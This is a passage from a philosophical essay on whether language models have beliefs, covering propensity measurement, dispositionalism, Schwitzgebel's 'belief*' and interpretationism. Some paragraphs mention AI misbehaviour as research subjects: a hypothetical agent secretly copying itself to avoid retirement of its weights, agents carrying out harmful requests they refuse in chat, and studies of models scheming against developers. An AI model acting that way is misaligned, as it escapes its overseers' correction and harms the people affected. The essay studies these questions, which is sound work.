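But people's behaviour can also be pattern-governed. Someone who orders a coffee makes the verb agree with the subject without intending to, but does intend to get a coffee. So the same behaviour can be pattern-governed in one respect and intentional in another. The fact that a model's output fits a pattern is therefore no reason to attribute intentions to the model, though it may still have them.

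### A formula for a propensity

A description without mental terms can be mathematically exact. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adapts item response theory, a method psychologists use to score tests. In the theory's usual form, the probability of a right answer rises steadily with the test-taker's ability. This form doesn't suit tendencies, because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little.

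One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very reckless chooser would go for the $500, and a rather cautious one would settle for the $10. On a scale where positive numbers mean aversion to risk, the item has a lower limit of −3 and an upper limit of 1. A model whose propensity lies between the limits will probably choose well. The probability of success is

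P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

where θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the item's lower and upper limits, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first σ falls towards 0 when the propensity is far below the lower limit, and the second does so when it is far above the upper limit.

The other two quantities adjust for the width of the interval. If r is half that width and a is the item's basic slope, then

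a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

These keep the highest probability at exactly 1 and the probability at each limit close to 0.5 for most intervals. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain the need for this with a model that is biased towards red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight bias leads to the wrong choice when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong bias does when it holds $200. The range of propensities that lead to the right choice is therefore narrower for the first item, though a model that prefers blue should get both right.

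For the lottery item, r is 2. With a slope of 1, a′ is exp(0.5), or about 1.649, and A is about 1.075.

| Propensity θ | First σ | Second σ | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula becomes the usual one for ability. The same mathematics can therefore describe both a model's abilities and its tendencies.

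### How well the measurements predict

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (pronouncing on matters beyond one's knowledge). They wrote about 250 multiple-choice items for each, all easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. They tested twelve models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and ten from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families. They estimated each model's propensity, θ, as the value that makes its record of right and wrong answers most probable.

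With no special instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, GPT-4o scored −1.34, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model scored 1.10. With these scores, the formula for the lottery item gives success probabilities of 0.63, 0.99 and 0.49, respectively. Anyone can check these predictions by running the models, and none of them refers to a model's hopes or fears.

The researchers also used system prompts to push each model to seven levels of a propensity, from −3 to 3. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level. Exceptions included the Nemotron model on introversion, where the correlation was only 0.12.

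A harder test is whether the scales help to predict behaviour on other tasks. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions it would answer correctly, first using only the abilities each question demands, then adding the question's propensity limits. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average score by just under 0.02, from a starting score between 0.67 and 0.69.

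The classifier was also tested on six existing benchmarks that were not designed with propensities in mind, including law-school and civil-service entrance questions. The gain was 0.019 when it had not trained on any questions from the benchmark being tested. Ten of twelve models showed an improvement, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0068). When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Propensities therefore add information, but so far only a little. The classifiers used the limits directly rather than the formula, so their success supports the scales more than the exact shape of the curve.

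In October 2026 an overlapping team published a much larger set of materials, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). It contains scoring guides and 8,376 test items for 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. One language model wrote each item for a target range of propensity levels, and another inferred the range from the finished item. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%, so the materials are fairly consistent with one another. The team has not yet used them to measure any model's propensities, and notes that no independent standard exists for the right range.

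The battery's labels include neuroticism, hedonism and the need for power, which sound like mental terms. The team took them from human psychology and warns that they could mislead people about what causes a model's behaviour. A defender of the minimal view can accept the labels as only names for scales. On that reading, a score of 2 for "need for power" describes which options a model picks in which situations, and it would be just as true if the scale were called "scale 6". However, psychological concepts guided which situations the team grouped together. Someone who had never heard of a need for power would probably not have put those items on one scale.

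### Questionnaires and agents

Researchers often measure a model's values by describing a situation and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will act. They imagine a questionnaire that asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself, given the chance, if it worked inside an AI company and learned from an email that the company would retire its weights tomorrow. An agent in that position would receive less explicit information. Its input might contain lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and, somewhere among them, a colleague's cheerful message about tomorrow's upgrade.

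The agent also issues commands instead of choosing between printed options. It acts over many steps, with feedback after each, and the surrounding software prompts it to plan and gives it a memory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the assumption that questionnaire answers carry over despite these differences "scaffold-generalization". Among the evidence against it, they cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

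The minimal view gives a reason to expect a gap between what a model says it would do and what it does. A person who answers "I would never do that" may be stating an intention, and we expect intentions to affect conduct. If we attribute no intentions to a model, its answer only manifests a disposition to complete questionnaires in a certain way. That disposition is different from its disposition to issue commands in a cluttered workspace, which researchers have to measure separately.

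Declining to infer one tendency from another also has a drawback, because an evaluator then has to test every arrangement in which people use the model. In the lottery items, a model makes choices instead of describing itself, but these items too are short texts with fixed options. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave agents to future work.

### Restraint about mental words

The minimal view has practical support from researchers who take no position on whether models have minds. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, examines claims that AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not want. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace recorded every session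 with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. The simpler hypothesis that Nim kept signing until the treat arrived explained this well.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. One of the papers they review states that transcripts make it clear that models "understand that they are scheming". They ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, add proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid mentalistic language that the evidence doesn't warrant. They want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

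It is hard to avoid mental terms consistently when describing a model's tendencies. Summerfield and colleagues themselves write of a model that gives a wrong answer although it "clearly knows the answer". They also define a propensity as a tendency to *attempt* an act, and attempting something normally involves having an aim. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid this by defining propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. An evaluator who wants to leave open whether a model has intentions needs a definition like theirs.

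### Mental talk as make-believe

Almost everyone who uses chatbots describes them as thinking, knowing and wanting things. Treating this talk as pretence lets people keep the habit while denying that it is literally correct. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from widely held theories on which words have meaning only if their producer has suitable intentions, follows conventions or stands in the right causal relation to the world. A chatbot's output is meaningless on these theories, but people clearly do learn things from chatbots, so Mallory proposes that the output is meaningful within a game of make-believe.

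The proposal uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what players in a game of make-believe should imagine. A doll is a prop for imagining a baby. For Mallory, the text on the screen is a prop for imagining that a character has said something. People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. You can learn where Crotone is from the statement that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, although Italy isn't a boot. In the same way, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, since Siri doesn't say anything, but you can still learn from it when to arrive.

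Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought such behaviour delusional. But if she had believed she was talking to a person, she should also have thought that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about turning it off at night. She was more likely pretending, and wanted privacy for it, like someone who cries at a play.

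This is less convincing for products that companies design to discourage detachment. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that companion apps such as Replika use emotional language and relationship-building to make the pretence hard to maintain. Shevlin also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. That belief is specifically about consciousness, and Mallory accepts that some users are deluded. Still, a third is a large share of users to treat as exceptions in an account of how people normally use chatbots.

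Mallory also goes further than the researchers who measure propensities. They leave out mental terms, whereas fictionalism implies that ordinary statements about what chatbots say and mean are false. That conclusion depends on the theories of meaning Mallory starts from. Mallory applies it only to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might satisfy those theories.

### "It only predicts tokens"

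A popular shortcut to the same conclusion is to argue that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices.

Shevlin objects that we can describe almost any complex system at several levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system does, the procedure by which it does it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, people detect whether their surroundings are too hot or too cold by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and those signals travel along nerves from the skin to the brain. All three descriptions can be true at once. If a complete account at a lower level ruled out a psychological one, a finished neuroscience would show that people have no beliefs either.

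The reply removes an obstacle but, as Shevlin recognises, doesn't show that any psychological description is true of a model. A thermostat also has a purpose, a procedure and parts. Some mental concepts do depend on the mechanism. For example, people with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery but can still solve puzzles about rotated objects, and we say that they do this without imagery rather than with a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and suggests that belief and desire are "shallow", meaning that they apply fairly independently of how a system works inside. Representationalists would dispute this for belief, which they think requires an inner state of the right sort.

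A related argument appeals to training rather than mechanism. A model may output "I feel happy" because people often say this in its training text. This explanation competes with the explanation that the model is happy, because it accounts for the same words without the feeling. Shevlin takes it as a good reason to distrust what models say about their own mental states, but not as proof that they have none.

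*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for any argument that mental explanations are superfluous. The rival explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be better. The paper argues that explanations based on token prediction usually fail the first condition. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" also completes a logical argument. A model trained on many such sentences may or may not have learned to reason in order to predict them, and the training objective doesn't settle which.

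Explaining a model's outputs as token prediction also does badly on the second condition. It makes fewer assumptions than a mental explanation, but it fits every possible output equally well. For example, a model is predicting tokens whether it passes or fails a test of tracking what a character in a story falsely believes. The hypothesis that a model can track beliefs in general is riskier and more useful, because it implies that the model will pass other tests of the same ability.

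This objection defeats the slogan but not the minimal view itself. A measured propensity does rule out some results. If Llama 3.2 chose the best lottery in all of a hundred independent runs, the estimate of 0.63 would be wrong. A defender of the minimal view would therefore do better to rely on measurements than on architecture. But measured tendencies aren't clearly an alternative to beliefs either, and dispositionalists hold that believing consists in having such tendencies.

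Another argument is that models lack something a mind must have. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent readers' thoughts and desires in order to predict text or earn approval. They add that almost every proposed requirement for having a mind is disputed. Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to respond to evidence is more plausible than most, but it counts against fewer systems as agents gain access to the world.

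Grzankowski and colleagues also cautiously suggest that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models is some evidence about what the word "belief" covers, and that models may have beliefs in a thin sense that requires much less than consciousness does. They admit that the thin accounts could be false as theories of human belief. They also face the worry that their conclusion is trivial, since any model that meets a thin definition of belief has beliefs by that definition. They reply that the thin definition picks out a real kind of mental state. Someone who holds the minimal view could agree that the state is real but ask what calling it "mental" adds.

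### Unnecessary or false

Suppose a neighbour has noticed that Marta carries an umbrella on nine out of ten mornings when the radio forecasts rain. If the radio forecasts rain tomorrow, the neighbour can predict that Marta will carry an umbrella without mentioning her beliefs. Marta still believes that it will rain, and the neighbour's ability to predict her behaviour without mentioning this belief is no evidence that Marta lacks it.

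Mental terms are unnecessary for some purposes, since people can use cheating rates and propensity scores to choose a model or decide how closely to watch it without describing it in those terms. It is much harder to establish that mental terms are unnecessary for every purpose. Interpretationists deny this because they think a mental description captures patterns that a list of tendencies misses. Showing that mental terms are false of a model takes a different kind of premise, that belief requires something the model doesn't have. Shanahan supplies such a premise for a simple chatbot, and Mallory borrows several from theories of meaning, but no measurement of a tendency could supply one by itself.

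An evaluator can also avoid mental terms without taking a side on whether the model has beliefs. Simplicity is a reason not to say that a model has beliefs when saying so doesn't help explain its behavior, but leaving the claim out is not the same as denying it.

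## The view that having the right dispositions is believing

Dispositionalists think a person's belief that it will rain consists in tendencies to pack an umbrella, tell friends to expect rain, feel surprised at a clear sky, and so on. Being an extravert likewise consists in tendencies such as enjoying parties, talking to strangers and taking the lead in a group, so it would be odd to ask whether someone is an extravert or merely has those tendencies. Dispositionalists think it can be just as odd to ask whether a language model has beliefs or "only" dispositions. The question still has some point, since a glass has dispositions but no beliefs. To answer it, a dispositionalist needs to find out which dispositions the model has and how reliably they show.

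### Brittleness, pride and belief

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle contrasted two sorts of disposition. Glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, and a man is a pipe-smoker if he tends to fill, light and draw on a pipe. Ryle called these dispositions "single-track" because they show themselves in nearly the same way every time. But no single type of reaction amounts to the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, so Jane Austen had to present the heroine's actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a great many situations.

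Belief is many-sided in the same way. A baker can be baking, but a grocer is never "grocing", only selling sugar or weighing tea. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle suggests that philosophers who look for a special inner act of believing make the same mistake as someone who has never seen a solicitor "solicitoring" and concludes that he must do it behind locked doors. A man can believe that the earth is round without repeating it to himself. Even if he did repeat it, we would not be satisfied that he believed it until he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other things that fit. Ryle also describes a skater who insists that the ice will bear but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His words are only part of the pattern, and the rest of his behaviour shows that he has doubts.

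But a disposition can be many-sided without being a belief. Ryle himself counts hardness as many-sided, because a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Daniel Dennett's example in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* is a bank balance, which consists in the bank's dispositions to honour your payments up to a certain amount, charge you at a certain rate, release cash from its machines, and so on indefinitely. Dispositionalists therefore have to say which many-sided dispositions are beliefs, and they have given two main answers.

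### Acting as if something were true

The first answer concerns only what a system does and how its states lead to one another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this narrow dispositionalism, and call a theory wide if it also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. Robert Stalnaker's narrow version, from 1984, defines belief and desire together. Someone believes that P if she is disposed to do what would usually get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to do what would usually make P true if her beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a similar definition of belief in 1990, on which someone who believes that P is disposed to act as if P were true, given her desires, needs and circumstances.

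This definition allows for someone who expects rain, as Marta does, but leaves the umbrella at home because she enjoys getting soaked. Opposite actions can manifest the same belief, so an observer has to work out a person's beliefs and desires together from all her behaviour. The definition also separates belief from hardness, since a believer's actions are organised around a state of affairs that may not be real.

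Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI agents meet this definition. Their main example is an agent in Smallville, the virtual town whose characters have written memory streams. They take the agent to believe that P when its memory stream contains a sentence stating P, and to desire that P when the stream contains a sentence stating that it desires P. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count this behaviour as part of a broader disposition to do what would make the party succeed, given what the agent had observed. They conclude that every viable narrow theory implies that such agents have beliefs and desires.

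One party shows only what an agent did. The agent has the disposition only if it would also have changed its plans had it observed, say, that the venue was closed. The software lets agents revise their plans in response to events, which supports the claim. But on this account the believer is the whole system, including the stored sentences. Deleting every entry about the party would remove the pattern without changing the weights. This helps explain why Goldstein could be confident about agents but, in his paper with Levinstein, leave open whether ChatGPT has robust dispositions to act.

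Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, a simple program trained by reinforcement could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goal. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to require a richer pattern of dispositions for belief.

### Stereotypes

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the second answer. He starts from what he calls a dispositional stereotype, which is the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a state. To believe that P is to match the stereotype for believing that P closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, whose stereotype contains three kinds of disposition:

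- Behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest.
- Cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to enter other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise on finding the fridge empty.

Including cognitive dispositions seems to make the account circular, because it explains one belief by mentioning others. Schwitzgebel replied in 2002 that he was trying to describe when a person has a belief, not to replace all talk of beliefs with talk of something else. In a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he adds that a technique of David Lewis's could in principle remove the circularity. The technique defines all the mental terms at once by their places in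 a single network, which connects to the world only through behaviour and experience.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Joe may know that he has beer but deny it to a guest because he is stingy. This doesn't count against his having the belief, because his stinginess explains the denial and confines it to a narrow range of situations. Similarly, a packed glass is still fragile even though the packing keeps it from breaking. If Joe denied having beer for no reason, the denial would count against his having the belief. The same distinction is useful for chatbots. If a system prompt tells a model to play a medieval sailor and it then denies that America exists, the role explains the denial and confines it. If the model occasionally denies this in answer to plain questions, with nothing to explain the denial, that counts against its having the belief.

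Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, compares beliefs with personality traits. People are extraverts because they show a pattern of talking, enjoying company and taking the lead. Something in their brains presumably causes the pattern, but a person with the same pattern and a very different brain would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel calls his account of belief "superficial" because it identifies belief with such patterns rather than with whatever underlies them. He imagines that a twenty-second-century scanner finds, in the brain of a woman named Andi, whatever structure a rival theory identifies with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. Yet Andi would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, would take a six-foot giraffe in a photograph for an older one, and would be surprised if a zookeeper corrected her. Schwitzgebel thinks most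 people would deny that she has the belief, despite the scan.

He also gives a practical argument. Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, both act, think and feel like people who find plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan's mind has an unusual internal structure. If "belief" applied only to Trina, we would need another word for what they have in common, and we would use that word far more often, because it would help us choose their birthday presents. This argument will not persuade someone who wants to know what *causes* Trina's reactions, but it explains why the everyday word "belief" might refer to patterns of acting, thinking and feeling.

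### In-between believers

If believing means matching a pattern of dispositions, a system can match it partly. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about grammar, but we should say that she doesn't if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when she speaks. In Schwitzgebel's view, no further fact settles what she *really* believes.

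Ellen is sure of the rule in one situation and speaks against it in another. This differs from low confidence, since someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning is unsure all the time. A language model that assigns 60% probability to one answer may resemble either person, and its score on a single prompt does not show which. An evaluator would have to vary the wording and the task to see whether its answers change.

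Schwitzgebel warns that stereotypes of belief would have little use if cases like Ellen's were the norm. We can usually infer the rest of a person's dispositions from some of them. For example, someone who says the bridge is closed will normally take another route. The gap between models' questionnaire answers and their conduct as agents suggests that this inference is much less safe with a model, so a belief stereotype may save an evaluator less work.

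### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. In the meantime they will want to say what such systems are likely to do, so he proposes the term belief* ("belief-star"). A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that can be described through networks of behavioural ones. He lists five conditions for a language model, and one of his examples is the belief* that Paris is the capital of France.

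The first condition is that the model would consistently output the proposition, or something with similar content, in reply to direct questions. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "C'est Paris" count as the same answer here. A model that output any of them in reply to most ordinary wordings of the question would meet the condition.

Second, the model would frequently output the proposition, or text that fits it, when the subject comes up during another task. If asked to plan a weekend in the French capital, it should suggest the Louvre and not a restaurant in Lyon. This condition rules out a model that can answer the quiz question but can't use the answer for anything else.

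Under the third condition, the model should rarely deny that Paris is the capital of France or produce text that would read as an admission of ignorance if a person had written it. It should also rarely deny what plainly follows. If it believes* that Paris is on the Seine, for instance, it should not output that the French capital is nowhere near that river.

The relevant dispositions also include making inferences. Suppose the model also believes* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Together, the two propositions imply that the tower is in the capital of France. When this conclusion matters to the text the model is about to produce, such as advice on which European capitals to visit for famous towers, the model should commonly output the conclusion or enter a state that makes it easier to output later. The second option allows for inferences that never appear in the text, and it identifies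 the inner state only by its effects.

Finally, these dispositions must be fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the proposition. The model should keep giving the same answer throughout a long conversation and when a user simply insists on Lyon. If it receives a credible report that the French government has moved the capital, Schwitzgebel's wording permits it to change its answer but doesn't require it to. His condition is therefore weaker than Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to revise a belief in light of evidence.

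Schwitzgebel finds that models show "excellent stability" on widely shared knowledge of this kind and draw the right inferences from it, though he refers readers to work by Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla that raises doubts. He gives no figures for "consistently", "frequently" or "rarely". He regards this vagueness as an advantage, since people are inconsistent too and an attribution need only be good enough for its purpose. Two evaluators could agree about every rate and still disagree about whether the model has the belief*, just as two friends can agree about how Marta behaves at parties and disagree about whether to call her an extravert.

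### Two places to the right of manganese

On 11 March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron. It then correctly worked out that the element must be number 27, since manganese is number 25, but said that number 27 was iron. Finally, it listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and changed its answer to cobalt. On other occasions it got the question right. Schwitzgebel concluded that the model probably had no belief* about the elements' relative positions, although many of its sentences suggested one.

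Nobody seems to have published the same test on the models of late 2026, but it would be surprising if they often failed to count two places along a row. Correct answers to one question would meet only the first condition, however, and the rest require systematic tests of consistency. Schwitzgebel's other example may be less dated. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs, sometimes ranked eggs above waffles, and sometimes expressed no preference until he pressed it. Training that rewards correct answers tends to make a model's answers about chemistry more stable, but there is no correct answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. So a very capable model could believe* a great deal about the elements without believing* anything about which breakfast food is better.

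### The role of consciousness

Schwitzgebel does not think belief* is belief. A model that met all five conditions perfectly but had no experiences would lack every phenomenal disposition in the stereotype. It would never feel surprise, doubt or confidence, or say anything to itself in silent speech. He considers these dispositions too central to leave out, because when we ask what a friend believes, we want to know about her inner life as well as her behaviour. The model would match one important part of the stereotype but depart sharply from another, so at best it would be an in-between believer, like Ellen, though for a different reason.

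Schwitzgebel supports this with the case of someone who calls plaid dungarees hideous and refuses to wear them but feels a secret delight whenever she sees a pair. Most people would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. The case shows that having the wrong experiences can count against a belief, but it is less clear that having no experiences does. He expects people's intuitions to divide over a being that behaves like a believer and feels nothing.

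Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think belief does not depend on consciousness, and point out that few theories of belief have said that it does. They argue that if aliens made contact with us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they could have experiences. Schwitzgebel also uses aliens to show that internal structure does not matter, but he stipulates that his are conscious, so his examples cannot settle whether belief depends on consciousness. He could reply that we would credit the aliens with beliefs because we would assume they were conscious, which many people do not assume about chatbots.

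Schwitzgebel already allows something similar for animals. People say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, although it has none of the linguistic dispositions in the human stereotype. His explanation is that we tacitly disregard those dispositions, since nobody thinks dogs can talk. Belief* leaves out the phenomenal dispositions in much the same way, but a user who hears that a chatbot "believes" something may well be misled about whether it feels anything.

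### Dropping the asterisk

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop marking the difference with an asterisk, which is hard to pronounce. He imagines a robot that assists a nurse and normally fetches a patient's pills from a certain drawer. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. When the pills are due, it goes to the old drawer, finds nothing, asks whether anybody has moved them and starts to search. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. He expects that after enough of these conversations, the question whether the robot "really" believes anything will seem like "a philosopher's quibble".

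Some researchers already apply the word "belief" to language models without qualification. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk in which the speaker planned to work out what language models value from their "reported beliefs" and their choices in medical decisions. An audience member objected to the word because it isn't clear that models have beliefs as people do. The speaker replied that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

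The prediction is about how people will use the word "belief". If it comes to cover what "belief*" covers now, the sentence "the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer" will become true without any change in the robot. Schwitzgebel expects people who care whether the robot is conscious to keep asking about that, but they will then need another word to do so.

### Are beliefs like personality traits?

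In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the comparison between beliefs and character traits on which Schwitzgebel's account rests. They argue that greedy or short-tempered people behave in characteristic ways, but that a belief by itself doesn't incline a person to any particular behaviour, because what she does also depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who thought that a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank it, believing that it would kill him.

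Moore and Botterill say that dispositionalists make their case with unusually convenient examples. People who believe it is raining usually take umbrellas, because most people want to stay dry. But someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. might leap out of bed, go back to sleep, or do any number of other things, depending on whether they have a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has almost no regular connection with what ordinary people want. The only disposition left for it is to give the right answer when asked, which Moore and Botterill call a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism. A believer could also reply "What's it to you?", so even that disposition holds only for people who want to be informative.

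This objection is especially strong for chatbots, because much of the evidence that a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France comes from something like a quiz. Post-training makes most models answer as though they wanted to be informative, so their answers are in one way more reliable evidence than a person's. But answering questions is a narrow pattern of behavior, and it is mainly the second and fourth conditions, on relevance and inference, that broaden it.

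Schwitzgebel seems not to have replied to Moore and Botterill by name, but his later paper suggests an answer. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts the tendency to do so as part of the belief, so behavior that comes from an unusual desire can still fit the pattern. Stalnaker's definition also allows for unusual desires, because it covers the believer's desires "whatever they are". Owens (2014) proposes instead that a person's beliefs, desires and traits together consist in her dispositions, so no belief needs its own stereotype.

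Moore and Botterill anticipate part of this reply. They say that a list of what people would do at 6.30 a.m. under every possible desire would be endlessly complicated, and that it is awkward to define beliefs through desires if desires are dispositions too. The length of the list is not a serious problem, since Ryle said the list for gregariousness would be endless too, and we can produce new entries as needed. But we can do so only because we know the content of the belief and can work out what would make sense if it were true. Moore and Botterill take this as a sign that a belief is a piece of stored information that causes the dispositions rather than consisting in them. Their objection seriously weakens the comparison with traits. It is less of a problem for Stalnaker's theory, which never relied on typical reactions. The dispute there is over whether the content must be stored somewhere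 inside the believer.

Moore and Botterill also claim to explain in-between cases better than Schwitzgebel does. Twenty years after university, you may fail to recall that an old friend's name was Konstantin but still pick it out of a list. Antonio is sure there is a higher power when he is in church but doubts it in debates. Schwitzgebel treats the two cases alike. For Moore and Botterill, you have a stored belief that has become hard to retrieve, whereas Antonio has two conflicting beliefs. Schwitzgebel can agree that the causes differ and are worth studying, since he says only that they don't settle what to call the result. The causes would matter more than the name to someone trying to repair a model that gives the wrong answer.

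### Avoiding attribution, or beginning it

Someone can use belief* without abandoning the minimal view. The five conditions treat a model's outputs as having content, since only a meaningful string can deny that Paris is the capital. But Schwitzgebel's wording relies on how readers would naturally interpret the text if a human had written it, and even Mallory, who thinks chatbots literally say nothing, can accept that. Like David Chalmers's term quasi-belief, belief* describes a system without settling whether it really believes.

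Saying that a model believes something is still a stronger description than a cheating rate or a propensity score, because it predicts that the model's answers, inferences and denials about one proposition will be consistent with each other. That prediction can fail, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and manganese.

How much belief* differs from belief depends on what one thinks belief is. A narrow dispositionalist thinks they are the same, because a system with the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions already has everything that belief requires. Schwitzgebel thinks belief* lacks a large part of belief, and a representationalist will regard the pattern of dispositions as at most evidence of belief. Getting used to saying "believes" doesn't show which of them is right. A hospital can use belief* to predict where its robot will look for the pills, but the term leaves open whether the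 robot feels any surprise when the drawer is empty.

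## The view that to believe is to be predictable as a believer

Suppose staff can always predict where the nurse's robot will look for the pills by asking where it last detected them. Schwitzgebel would count this as evidence of a belief*. Interpretationists think that if the method works in enough different situations, the robot has an ordinary belief that the pills are in the drawer. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise it as the view that having beliefs and desires consists in speaking and acting in ways that an interpreter can suitably interpret as rational, given those beliefs and desires.

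### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we use what a thing is made of and the laws of physics to predict what it will do, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and we have to return to the physical stance.

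We take the intentional stance toward something when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trick of the light or a trusted friend who lied.

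We can apply all three stances to a chatbot. An engineer could in principle follow the currents in the chips, or calculate every token's score from the weights. A user who has just mentioned a nut allergy does neither, but still expects the chatbot to leave walnuts out of the recipe. She cannot predict its exact words, but Dennett points out that we cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech either, though we may be confident that the politician will side with the unions.

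A thing's behaviour can fit a mental description without justifying it. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew it would, and we chose its beliefs to match. To justify attributing beliefs, the intentional stance has to give us predictions we did not already have. With people and animals, it is often the only practical way to make such predictions.

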